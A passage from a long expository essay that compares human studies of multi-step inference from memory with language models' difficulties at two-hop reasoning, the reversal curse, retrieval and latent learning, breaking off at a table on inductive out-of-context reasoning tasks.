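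This takes more than one pass because the face is not part of the question. Older models of this type compare only the items on the screen with memory, so they would not break the tie. REMERGE also compares what it has just retrieved, repeating the process over 300 small steps. Kumaran and McClelland cite anatomical evidence that the output of the hippocampus can return to it as input. The looped language models described earlier benefit in a similar way, because their second run can use what the first one found.

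However, the associative inference task is easier than a two-hop question in one important way, because the participant sees both the lemon and the hammer. She could look up the face that goes with each at the same time and notice that they match. Small language models without a loop could do something like this when they compared two people's ages. REMERGE requires feedback because it has only one layer of stored pairs. To produce "hammer" from the lemon alone, the participant would have to find the face first. This may be partly why the students tested by van Kesteren and colleagues found it harder to produce a linked picture than to choose it.

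REMERGE also offers a different explanation of the brain scans. Kumaran and McClelland simulated the worse and better groups in Zeithamova and Preston's experiment by changing only the strength of the direct memories, from 1.47 to 1.52 on the model's scale. The stronger memories raised both the scores on indirect pairs and the activity during B–C, because a stronger memory of the lemon and the face helps with the later inference and also responds more when the face appears again. So activity during learning can predict success even if people store no link between the lemon and the hammer until they need it.

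This shows only that separate memories could produce the results. The researchers searched informally for settings that fitted the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence. The model also got one detail of Shohamy and Wagner's experiment wrong, predicting that activity would rise during training even in the group that performed worse.

### Does B beat D?

In transitive inference experiments, people learn an order from its neighbouring pairs. They see two patterns at a time, choose one and find out whether they were right. They learn that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. The experimenter then shows them B and D, which they have never seen together. B and D make the best test because A always wins and E always loses, so people can get any pair that includes A or E right without knowing the order.

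REMERGE can solve this in much the same way. B and D both activate C, which strengthens the memories that B beats C and C beats D, so the model chooses B.

People can also become able to make the inference some time after learning the pairs. Kumaran and McClelland describe an experiment by Ellenbogen and colleagues (2007) in which 56 people learned a six-item order. Those tested after 20 minutes were at chance on new pairs, though they knew about 90% of the trained ones. Those tested after 12 hours or more got 75% of the new pairs right, with no further training. REMERGE can reproduce this improvement if the direct memories get stronger during the delay, but memories usually fade. The model also can't explain why sleep helped more with items far apart in the order than with close ones. Kumaran and McClelland therefore allow that people may form new links while they rest or sleep between learning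 and the test.

People can choose B over D without making any inference, however. B and D are each correct in one of their two pairs, but B has appeared with A, which is always correct, and D with E, which never is. If an item gains some value from its partners, people will come to like B more, and they can choose it on that basis without knowing that there is an order. For example, suppose an item's value is the share of its pairs in which it is correct, plus a tenth of the average share for its partners. B's partners are A (1) and C (0.5), so its value is 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.575. D's partners are C (0.5) and E (0), so its value is 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525.

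Choosing by reward history is a shortcut in the same sense as going straight from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023) concludes that models based on reward history fit most of the published data on transitive inference reasonably well. According to *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* (2024), animals from fishes to lemurs choose as if they had made the inference, and reward learning can produce such choices. The associative inference task largely avoids this shortcut because the hammer and the shoe have equal reward histories.

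Longer orders are harder to get right from reward history alone. In an order of seven items, C and E would both have a value of 0.55 by the calculation above, because all their partners win half the time. *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies* (2012) found that participants chose nearly perfectly with seven items. Of the 26 participants, 25 became proficient, and they also knew the order well afterwards. The study argues that reward history may explain scores of around 60% on five items, but that people need to know the order to do this well on seven.

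Kumaran and McClelland suggest a more direct test. After people learn that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to F, the experimenter teaches them that F beats A, which turns the order into a circle. B is now three steps from E in either direction. Someone who combines separate memories should therefore choose B and E equally often, while someone who relies on reward history should still prefer B, because the new training shows neither item and so doesn't change their values. Small studies with chimpanzees and rats suggest that adding such a pair disrupts the animals' choices, but the test needs more subjects.

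### Success without knowing the order

Greene and colleagues (2001) asked whether people could choose B over D without being aware of the order. They told participants only to learn by trial and error, as an animal would have to. The participants reliably chose B, and some seemed unaware of the order when questioned afterwards. Frank and colleagues (2005) also reported success without awareness. By contrast, Smith and Squire (2005) linked successful inference to conscious knowledge of the order.

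Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure awareness. *Transitivity performance, relational hierarchy knowledge and awareness* (2013) compared the usual questionnaire with a test of how accurately people could recall the order. Among people whose instructions gave no hint of an order, recall of the order predicted success on the new pairs, but questionnaire scores did not. Some of the "unaware" people in earlier studies may therefore have known more than the questionnaires detected. However, knowing the order after the test does not prove that someone used it during the test, because she might reconstruct it from the choices she has just made, such as B over D.

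So a failure to report the order is not enough to show that someone made an inference without awareness. The experimenter must also rule out reward history, ask about each answer soon after the person gives it, and use a measure that can detect partial knowledge, such as a choice among options or a confidence rating. People who are more confident when right than when wrong have some access to what they know. It is also risky to rely on the success of the people with the lowest awareness scores, because measurement error will give low scores to a few people who knew the order.

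Awareness is also hard to test in associative inference, because someone who remembers both direct pairs can name the face that connects the lemon and the hammer when asked, even if she didn't think of it when she chose. The most informative cases would be people who have forgotten the direct pairs. If they still chose the hammer reliably, but were at chance when picking the face from several options and no more confident when right than when wrong, they would be using a link they could not explain. This would also be good evidence that they had formed the link before the test, since they would have had no separate memories left to combine. But they might have noticed the connection during learning and since forgotten the face. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to ask about the connection during learning, which would draw attention to it.

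Samrani, Lundquist and Pudas (2022), in *Healthy Middle-Aged Adults Have Preserved Mnemonic Discrimination and Integration*, met some of the conditions for such a test. They did not warn their 81 participants about having to connect pairs, and gave them five seconds to say whether two scenes went with the same face. Adults in their twenties and forties did equally well. The researchers suspected that people link memories automatically and largely without awareness, so they counted an answer as correct whether or not the person remembered the direct pairs. But they tested fewer than half of those pairs, so for most faces they could not have known whether a participant still remembered both pairs.

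## People who must answer at once, or without inner speech or awareness

The students who worked out that apple seeds contain cyanide had unlimited time, could talk to themselves silently and had consciously read both facts. Experimenters can take away time, inner speech or awareness to test whether people can still reason in steps, but they cannot limit a person to the equivalent of a single forward pass, which is all a model uses when it answers at once.

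### How long it takes to check a familiar fact

Collins and Quillian (1969) timed people as they judged simple sentences true or false. Quillian had written a computer program that saved space by storing each fact once, at the most general level where it was true. In such a system, "can sing" is stored with canaries, "can fly" with birds and "has skin" with animals. To confirm that a canary has skin, the program has to go from canary to bird to animal, where it finds "has skin". If human memory has the same structure, people should take longer to confirm "a canary has skin" than "a canary can sing".

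Response times rose with each extra level. Sentences like "a canary can sing" took about 1.31 seconds on average, those like "a canary can fly" 1.38 and those like "a canary has skin" 1.47. Reading the sentence and pressing the button take up much of that time, so only the differences are informative. Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* estimates that each extra level adds about 75 milliseconds. On this reading, people can chain three facts in hardly more time than they need to retrieve one.

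But people may be slow to confirm that canaries have skin simply because they rarely think of the two together. Conrad (1972) found that the strength of such associations explained response times better than the number of levels did. Schatz (1976), in *On the Representation and Use of Semantic Categories*, also cites a finding by Rips, Shoben and Smith (1973) that contradicts the hierarchy, which is that people confirm that something is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although they should reach "mammal" first. Typicality also affects speed. Langston notes in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8* that people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, although both are one step from "bird" in the hierarchy.

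Smith, Shoben and Rips (1974) explained these results without chaining, by proposing that people compare the features of the item and the category. A robin has so many of the usual features of birds that a quick overall comparison is enough, whereas a penguin requires a second, slower check of the features that define a bird. Hampton (1997) later analysed the times for 531 words in 12 categories. How readily people named an item as a member of its category and how typical they considered it both helped to predict the times, but how familiar the item was did not. So familiarity with the connection seems to matter, rather than familiarity with the word.

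### Chains of invented categories

Because experimenters can't control what people already know about real categories such as canaries, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, taught students invented categories with names like HOBNIK and SUP, arranged in four levels. In one experiment, students learned to name drawings of bugs at every level. In another, they memorised a tree diagram of the names. Both groups confirmed sentences that spanned all four levels faster than sentences about neighbouring levels, which is the opposite of what chaining predicts.

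The students had probably found ways to avoid chaining. The most general categories of bug had a single defining feature, such as an angular body, so a student could check that feature and ignore the levels in between. The tree diagram showed the two top categories on opposite sides of the page. A student who remembered that a name was on the left could tell its top category without retracing the branches.

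Chaining appeared only when the researchers made these strategies hard to use. They had 22 students memorise 16 separate sentences, such as "All HOBNIKs are FACNERs" and "All FACNERs are SUPs". The students then judged new sentences, such as "All HOBNIKs are SUPs". The researchers told them that such conclusions follow, and asked them to be accurate but to respond as soon as they had an answer. The table compares their results on true sentences with the times for familiar facts, counting facts as Collins and Quillian did.

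| Facts needed | Familiar facts, time | Murphy and colleagues, time | Murphy and colleagues, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.31 s | 3.3 s | 87% |
| Two | 1.38 s | 5.3 s | 67% |
| Three | 1.47 s | 6.9 s | 69% |

The first extra fact added 2.0 seconds and the second added 1.6, each more than twenty times the 75 milliseconds for canaries. Practice might make each step faster, but a difference this large suggests that people who confirm that canaries have skin usually don't reason from canaries being birds and birds being animals. They may have stored the conclusion, or they may compare features, and either would be a shortcut much like the ones that inflate models' scores on real facts.

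The accuracy figures need correcting for guesses, since every sentence was either true or false. In the last recall test before the judgements, the students completed 91% of the memorised sentences correctly. If that reflects how well they knew each fact, they made the two-fact inference in about 40% of the cases where they knew both facts. If their 87% accuracy when judging the memorised sentences is a better measure, they made it in about 60%. Murphy and colleagues suspect that unsure students leaned towards "false", which was the wrong answer for all of these sentences, so both estimates may be too low.

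Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can reason along such chains but avoid it when they can. In their example, a friend has a new kind of dog called a muffelet. You would assume it has four legs and probably barks, and you must have inferred this from its being a dog because you know nothing else about muffelets. A marine biologist, by contrast, doesn't need to infer that killer whales breathe air, because she has known it for years.

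### First answers under a deadline

Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people to answer reasoning problems twice. The first time, people had little room for deliberate thought because they faced a deadline of a few seconds, a memory task such as remembering a pattern of dots, or both. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they wanted. In such problems, logic often conflicts with common knowledge. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, then whales can walk, although in fact they can't.

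Many psychologists had assumed that the first answer to such a problem comes from intuition and is usually wrong, and that people get it right only by stopping to correct themselves. Bago and De Neys found instead that when people's final answer was right, their first answer had usually been right as well. People also gave these correct first answers quickly and confidently. In later experiments, the same researchers found that many people who solved the bat-and-ball problem had also solved it on their first attempt. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10.)

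Some of the correct first answers to the logic problems must be luck, since there were only two options, though people's confidence suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. A right answer under pressure doesn't necessarily come from logic either. Ghasemi and colleagues (2022) found that people's quick sense of whether an argument is valid can depend on superficial features that valid arguments usually have. People had similar intuitions about some invalid arguments with the same features.

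Practice seems to help people answer correctly under a deadline, even when they first had to work through the method slowly. Boissin and colleagues (2021) briefly explained the solution of the bat-and-ball problem to people who had got it wrong, and many of them then solved new versions on their first, hurried attempt. Raoelison and colleagues (2021) found that students near the end of secondary school gave more correct first answers than younger students.

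The whale problem also takes less work than the question about Russ's spouse, because both premises are on the screen, including the linking word "mammals", and nobody has to retrieve anything. The closest equivalent for a model is a question with both facts in the prompt, and models also do much better on those. The dot memory task occupies visual memory, so people can still say "whales are mammals, so they can walk" to themselves before the deadline.

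Sackur and Dehaene (2009) studied a smaller chain in much more detail. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and then said whether the result was larger or smaller than five. Both steps are easy, but the second depends on the result of the first. For example, adding two to 4 gives 6, so the answer is "larger" even though 4 is smaller than five. Adding two to 2 gives 4, so both the digit and the sum are smaller than five.

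By comparing such cases and controlling when people had to respond, Sackur and Dehaene could tell which number people were comparing with 5. People began the comparison before they had finished the addition, and at first they used the digit on the screen. Someone who has to answer too early therefore tends to say whether 4 is larger than 5, instead of whether the sum is. The equivalent mistake with Russ would be to give the city where he was born instead of the city where his spouse was born.

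The effect of a deadline depends on how well people have practised the inference. If they have practised it enough, or have stored its conclusion, they can often answer correctly within a few seconds. If they have to find an intermediate result first, a short enough deadline makes them carry out the second step on the wrong input. With a little more time, the same people can easily add two to a number and compare the sum with five.

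### Reasoning while repeating a word

Experimenters often interfere with inner speech by having people repeat a word such as "the" aloud while they work on a problem. Doing any two things at once can lower performance, so a good experiment also includes a wordless second task, such as tapping a rhythm, for comparison.

Gilhooly and colleagues (1993) used this method with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises like the one about whales. Repeating words disrupted people's reasoning much less than producing random numbers, a task that demands constant attention. The researchers concluded that inner speech played a minor part and general attention a major one. In the same year, Toms, Morris and Ward reported similar results for "if ... then" arguments. Neither repeating words nor doing a spatial task had much effect, but remembering other material at the same time made people less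 accurate on the harder inferences.

However, people in such experiments can usually see the premises or have just read them. Inner speech may help more when they have to keep track of what they are doing. Emerson and Miyake (2003) found that people who were repeating a word had more trouble switching between two kinds of sum, especially when little on the page showed which to do next. Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed 101 studies of verbal interference and found that inner speech probably helps with mental arithmetic, with reminding oneself of the task, and with remembering things that have obvious names. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about visual details or things that are hard to name.

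A two-hop question from memory could well be one of the harder cases, because someone who has retrieved "Hay" has to keep the name in mind while she tries to recall Hay's birthplace, and an obvious way is to repeat it silently. But a single name is easy to remember for a second or two, even while saying "the, the, the". Interference would probably do more harm on longer chains, where people have to remember several results and the remaining steps.

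### People who report little inner speech

Some people say they hardly ever talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) proposed the name anendophasia for an absence of inner speech and compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little remembered fewer words in a verbal memory task and had more trouble judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, and category names affected their visual judgements about as much as they affected the other group's.

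The result for switching seems to conflict with the experiments on word repetition. People who rarely use inner speech may have learned to keep track of a task in some other way. Someone who depends on inner speech has no time to find a substitute when an experimenter suddenly takes it away. If so, experiments with word repetition will exaggerate how much people need inner speech to reason.

None of the four tasks required combining facts, so the study is only indirect evidence about two-hop questions. It also relies on people's descriptions of their own thoughts, which may be inaccurate. People may use inner speech without noticing it, or may not count a brief, half-formed phrase as speech.

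### Reasoning after losing language

People with global aphasia, usually caused by a large stroke in the left half of the brain, lose far more than inner speech, as they can hardly produce or understand sentences. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review evidence that some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. Consistent with this, brain scans of healthy people show that the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all during many of these tasks.

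In one of the clearest studies, Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia. The men could no longer use word order to tell who had done what to whom in a sentence like "the lion killed the man". Yet they could tell 5 − 12 from 12 − 5. They could also solve problems with brackets, such as 5 × (6 + 2), although they had lost the grammar needed to state them in a sentence. The multiplication in that problem depends on the result of the addition, so it is a chain in the same sense as the digit task.

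Other patients do less well. Baldo and colleagues (2005) gave stroke patients a card-sorting test in which they had to discover the sorting rule and notice when it changed. Patients with worse language did worse on the test, and healthy people did worse when they had to repeat a word aloud. But strokes that damage language more severely often also damage nearby brain areas with other functions, so the correlation among patients doesn't prove that they failed for lack of language. A few people with almost no language who can still reason are better evidence on whether reasoning requires it.

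These people had used language for decades before their strokes, and language may have taught them methods that they could later use without it. Researchers also cannot use sentences such as "Russ is married to Hay" to test the reasoning of patients who do not understand sentences, so they use numerals, pictures and objects. The associative inference task would suit such patients, since it needs only pictures of a lemon, a face and a hammer.

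Losing inner speech makes some kinds of reasoning slower and less reliable in people, mainly those that require keeping several things in mind, but it does not prevent multi-step inference. A person without inner speech can still hold an intermediate result in mind for several seconds and use it in the next step. A model that answers at once has no equivalent of that time, so this doesn't mean that people can do what the model has to do.

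### Numbers that people do not consciously see

In one of their experiments, Sackur and Dehaene showed the digit briefly and masked it with other shapes so that people did not consciously see it. People had to respond even if they felt they were guessing. They did better than chance when they only had to do one operation, so the unseen digit had affected their answers. When they had to add or subtract two and then compare the result with five, they did no better than chance. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that each operation can happen without awareness but that chaining them requires it.

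This fits the theory that consciousness makes information available to many parts of the brain at once, which would let the result of the addition serve as the input to the comparison. But a weak signal could also explain the finding. Suppose that an unseen digit gets through on 10% of trials and that people guess on the rest. They will be right about 55% of the time on a single two-choice comparison. If adding a second step makes them guess on half of the trials where the digit gets through, they will score 52.5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance without a very large number of trials.

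Sklar and colleagues (2012) claimed the opposite, that people can solve problems with several steps without consciously seeing them. They showed a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other, which can keep the sum out of awareness for a second or more. People then read a visible number aloud, and were slightly faster when it was the answer to the hidden sum (here, 2). The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition.

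Moors and Hesselmann (2018) reanalysed the data and found only weak evidence for the effect. Most of the support disappeared when they allowed for differences between the particular numbers that people read aloud, as well as between people. A direct comparison did not support the claimed difference between subtraction and addition. When one number speeds up the reading of another, the benefit usually shrinks as the two numbers get further apart, so someone who had unconsciously arrived at 2 should have read 3 faster than 8. They found no sign of this pattern.

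Moors and Hesselmann also cite a failed attempt to replicate the result, and a criticism by Shanks (2017) of how such studies select their participants. Researchers test whether each person could see the hidden sums and exclude those who apparently could. Some of the people who remain did see something but scored badly on the test by chance. Their faster responses then look like unconscious arithmetic. Sklar and colleagues claimed in the same paper that people can understand hidden phrases, and Rabagliati, Robertson and Carmel (2018) could not confirm that either.

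The best current evidence suggests that people cannot chain two operations on something they have not consciously seen, or can do so only very weakly. Not consciously seeing the input seems to prevent the inference, whereas losing inner speech seems only to slow it. But experiments with masked digits and hidden sums can't test whether people connect two facts without noticing when they have seen both clearly, as some of the students who read about apple seeds may have done. As with transitive inference, finding out depends on asking people about each conclusion soon after they reach it.

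### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people combine two newly learned facts under a deadline. Murphy and colleagues came closest, but their students could take as long as they liked. On average, the students needed 3.3 seconds to judge a sentence they had memorised and 5.3 seconds to combine two sentences. With a limit of four seconds, a typical student could have recalled either fact but would not have finished combining them.

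Such a limit would still leave plenty of time for inner speech. A stricter experiment would first drill the individual facts until people could recall them in well under a second. It could then have people repeat a word aloud while they answered, shorten the deadline step by step, and record their wrong answers. People would also need to have learned where Russ himself was born. If they began to give that place as the answer, they would be making the same mistake as the people who compared the wrong digit with five.

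## Models that can bring back the original training text

A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze, but if it is hungry the next time, it goes straight to the food. It learned where the food was before it had any use for that knowledge. Blodgett introduced the term latent learning for this in 1929, and Tolman developed the idea in 1948.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models mostly lack this ability. They see the failure to combine newly learned facts, such as whom Russ married and where Hay was born, as one result of that lack. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" rewards a model for predicting "Hay" in that sentence, but not for answering other questions that the sentence could help with. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in ways it has never practised with that fact.

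On this account, people and animals often avoid the problem through episodic memory, which lets them recall particular past experiences much as they happened. One of the researchers, James McClelland, also helped build REMERGE, a model in which memories stay separate until someone needs to combine them. A language model could do something similar if it kept its training texts and copied the relevant ones into its prompt.

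### Who taught Aristotle?

The reversal curse illustrates the difference between a fact stored in a model's weights and one given in its prompt. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but may fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" It can answer both when the sentence is in the prompt, so it is able to reverse such facts.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Other facts had the name first in training, and when given one of those descriptions, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

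GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in what it knew about real people. It could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but given a parent it had named, it could identify the famous child only 33% of the time.

The usual explanation is that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, whereas the reverse question requires it to predict A after B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this, having found almost no difference between the two directions when the training text contained both. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), pretraining on trillions of tokens does not solve the problem, because many facts are rare. A rare fact may well appear in only one order.

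Newer models still answer reverse questions less accurately than direct ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One reverse question asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). When the models chose from four options, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The researchers conclude that models have stored these facts but have trouble recalling them.

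However, the options put "Oasis" in the prompt, so a model could check the fact in the direction it had learned. Written reasoning may help in the same way, because a model can list some bands and check each one. Written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not otherwise recall reliably, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, tested whether people reverse new associations even when doing so leads to mistakes. Participants saw one picture and chose which of two others went with it. If B was the right choice for A, A was a wrong choice for B. Participants made more mistakes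 when A was one of the options for B, which suggests that they had learned the pair in both directions.

This happened even when the first picture disappeared a second before the options appeared, and when no other pairs worked in both directions. Four pigeons in an earlier version of the experiment showed no such effect. People only had to choose between two pictures, so the human result doesn't show that they recall pairs equally well in both directions.

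### Tests with perfect retrieval

Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on four kinds of task to find out whether restoring the original text would help. Each task had a latent test, which required the model to use information from its training in a way it never had before.

| Task | What training included | Latent test | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 20,000 facts, of which all but 200 also appeared in reverse | The 200 missing reversals | Close to zero | High |
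| Codebooks | Complete tables for encoding messages, and messages that left some entries unused | Messages that needed only the unused entries | Close to zero | High |
| Categories | Statements about 1,100 things and their properties | Reversals and two-step inferences, with 64 options | Fairly good if similar things offered clues, otherwise lower | Somewhat better, mainly when there were few clues |
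| Mazes | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Routes to the other five | Low | Better, but far below the scores for familiar goals |

The codebook result is the most striking because the models, given the name of a codebook, could write out every entry, including the ones they had never used. They could also encode messages with the unused entries if the table was in the prompt, but not from memory. Presumably they could have solved this by writing out the table first, a chain of thought that restores the training text. That would not work as easily for reversals, because the model needs the name "Plato" to recall the sentence about him.

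For the retrieval tests, the researchers gave the models an "oracle", a perfect search system that always supplied at least one useful training text and, in most tasks, some irrelevant ones. The models had this help during training and testing, and the researchers did not train them to predict the retrieved text. When all the retrieved texts were irrelevant, the models failed the latent test on reversals. Training on larger batches of text did not help either. So the benefit came from having the right text in the prompt.

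Retrieving the right text was not enough by itself. In the first version of the reversal task, one in eight training examples paired a fact with its reverse, which gave the model practice in using one part of a prompt to predict another. Without these examples, accuracy on the latent test fell to about 12%, even with perfect retrieval. Accuracy was about 6% in a similar version of the codebook task. The researchers suspect that retrieval helped less with categories because that training text contained few clear examples like these. Models may therefore have to learn how to use a retrieved memory, much as the models in earlier sections had to practise using a fact as a second step.

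In the two clearest successes, the model also needed only one text. The sentence about Plato contains both names, and one table contains every entry in a codebook. Neither test required the model to find and combine two separate memories, as a person does when working out that apple seeds contain cyanide. The two-step questions about categories come closer, but retrieval improved results on that benchmark only modestly. The models that combined fictional facts when both were in the same prompt are better evidence that retrieval could help with two-hop questions.

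### Finding the right memory

A perfect search system avoids the hardest part of the problem, deciding which memory is relevant before the model sees it. In one of the maze experiments, the oracle even had to choose past routes that began near the model's current position. A real system has to make this decision itself, usually by comparing the question with its stored texts and choosing those with similar words or meanings.

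This could work for many two-hop questions if the system searches twice. A search for "Russ" would find the text about the marriage, which names Hay, and a search for "Hay" would then find the birthplace. Finding the right text is much harder when the stored fact and the question have nothing obvious in common. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she has a cat, and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. The cat matters because many lilies are poisonous to cats, but neither message contains that fact.

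Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built a test called InMind from 125 cases like this. In each case, they put the user's fact into a long series of conversations and waited 38 more sessions before asking two questions. One was directly about the fact, such as whether the user had any pets, and the other was a question whose answer should take the fact into account. GPT-5-mini answered the questions using different memory systems.

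| What GPT-5-mini received | Direct question correct | Indirect question correct |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant fact, in the prompt | Not tested | 84.0% |
| Results from the best of six memory systems | Up to 100% | At most 14.4% |
| Results from the best simple search | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| A short profile of the user, always in the prompt | 98.4% | 68.8% |

So the systems had stored the facts, and the model usually knew why they mattered. But when the question was about something like lilies, the six systems gave the model the relevant fact at most 12% of the time. Some of the few correct answers did not depend on memory. One simple search found the relevant fact in only one of the 125 cases, yet the model's answers counted as correct in 12. The model may have given general warnings that happened to cover the user's situation.

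Searching repeatedly did not help much. One system could take up to 15 steps and reword its searches, but it answered only 4.8% or 7.2% of the indirect questions correctly, depending on how it compared texts. To find the cat, it would have to connect lilies with danger to cats before retrieving anything that showed the user had one. It could also search for birds, small children and others that lilies might harm, but it would have to guess the right one.

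The profile worked much better because the model had the cat and the question about lilies in its context at the same time. The profile was a single file of up to 200 lines, which GPT-5-mini updated after each session. This is practical for a small number of facts, but when there are too many, the system has to choose which to keep before the user asks a question. This is similar to the difficulty Lampinen and colleagues found in training.

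InMind exaggerates how often ordinary searches fail because it deliberately excludes cases in which the fact and the question were obviously similar. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and a model could score well by giving too many warnings. These problems affect how far the scores apply elsewhere, but they probably don't explain a gap of nearly 70 percentage points.

The test also shows that the account of human memory does not explain how people find the right memory. If they connect the cat and the lilies by recalling a particular conversation, something has to bring that conversation to mind. Apple seeds are an easier case, since both facts mention pips. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that people also often fail to recall what they need, and that their experiments do not address how a memory system should find it.

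### Success without retrieval

Models sometimes combine facts without any retrieved text, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the account. Llama connected Nadia with the creator of Scala in some cases, and small looped models combined facts they had never practised combining. Lampinen and colleagues also describe a model that learned from separate documents that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. When asked to respond as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German.

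They suggest that a chain of associations may be enough in such cases, and note that success rates are usually low. They claim only that training fails when the new task is different enough from the old one. But they do not say how to measure the difference, so it is hard to predict which tasks a model will fail. For example, a two-hop question could count as a new use of two facts or as a chain of two familiar associations, and the account needs a way to decide which before anyone runs the test.

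The reversal curse also depends on how the model learns. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a model on sentences with a word blanked out, each followed by the complete sentence, such as "___ taught Aristotle. Plato taught Aristotle." This raised accuracy on the reversal task from Lampinen and colleagues from near zero to 99.5%, without retrieval at test time. On Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities, the same method reached 45%.

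This partly supports the original account, because the method worked only if training sometimes blanked out the name that the reverse question asked for. If "Plato" was never blanked out, accuracy was zero. The model also seemed to store the two directions separately, since a simple statistical test on its internal numbers could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. So the model had learned to answer the reverse question because training had included something very like it. Retrieval avoids the need to anticipate the question during training.

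Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, provide stronger evidence against a fixed limit. They fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", along with sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which state no new facts. The model then correctly answered up to 50% of reverse questions, such as who Bob's wife is, compared with almost none when it had learned only the original facts.

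Their analysis of a simplified, one-layer model suggests why such an empty sentence could help. In that model, training on it has the same effect as training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". If the model treats "Alice's husband" much as it treats "Bob", it can then answer that Bob's wife is Alice.

Something similar may happen in pigeons. Navarro and Wasserman describe an experiment in which pigeons learned to associate pairs of pictures, and some also practised matching each picture with itself. The pigeons with this extra practice were more likely to respond to the pairs in reverse. One explanation is that a pigeon treats the same picture differently as a question and as an answer, and that matching the picture with itself connects the two. Balesni and colleagues suspected much the same of language models that had learned "Hay" as an output and as an input. Later experiments have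 not always reproduced the pigeon result, and the extra practice does not reliably help when pigeons have to choose between two pictures.

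## Models that infer a hidden fact from scattered training examples

Retrieving the original text helps when one or two texts contain the facts needed to answer a question. It would help less with a fact that no single text states, such as a tax rate that must be inferred from a year's receipts. Language models can sometimes infer such facts during training and state them without written reasoning, even though they fail to chain two invented facts such as Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace.

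Most of the evidence comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, who called this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In each of five tasks, they chose a hidden value, such as the identity of a city, and fine-tuned models on thousands of short documents that each gave partial evidence about it. They then asked the models about the value in a different form, with no examples in the prompt and no written steps before the answer.

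### Naming a city from its distances

The researchers gave code names to five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Paris, for example, was "City 50337". Each training document gave the distance or direction between two places, usually a coded city and a known one. One might put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney, and another might place it north of Kinshasa. No document named a coded city or mentioned its country or food.

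A single distance leaves many possible locations, since all the places 16,900 km from Sydney form a large circle. The places 11,800 km from Santiago form another, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance can decide between them. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded them to the nearest hundred. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a model could not simply learn that City 50337 was next to Versailles.

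The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each coded city. The models could then predict distances to other faraway cities with a typical error of 283 km. When asked which city a code stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that knew the five cities but not which code belonged to which would score 20%.

The models also had to pick a common food of the coded city from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries. On average, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%. Corrected for lucky guesses, this means they knew the answer about 46% of the time. The question requires getting from the code to the country, then from the country to the dish. It resembles the question about Nadia and Scala, where a new name led to something the model already knew, except that here the model had to infer the first fact. But choosing among five dishes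 is easier than producing a name.

The set-up also made the task easier, because every prompt explained that a GPS company used the codes for real cities, and all five cities were famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing it from a small French city. The 56% therefore applies to cities that a model is already likely to name.

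Even then, the models did not consistently use what they had inferred. Their predictions were worse for distances under 2,000 km, including the distance between a coded city and the same city under its real name, probably because they rarely had to produce small numbers in training. A model might identify City 50337 as Paris and still place it far from Paris.

### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks had less to do with knowledge of the world.

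| Task | A training example | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
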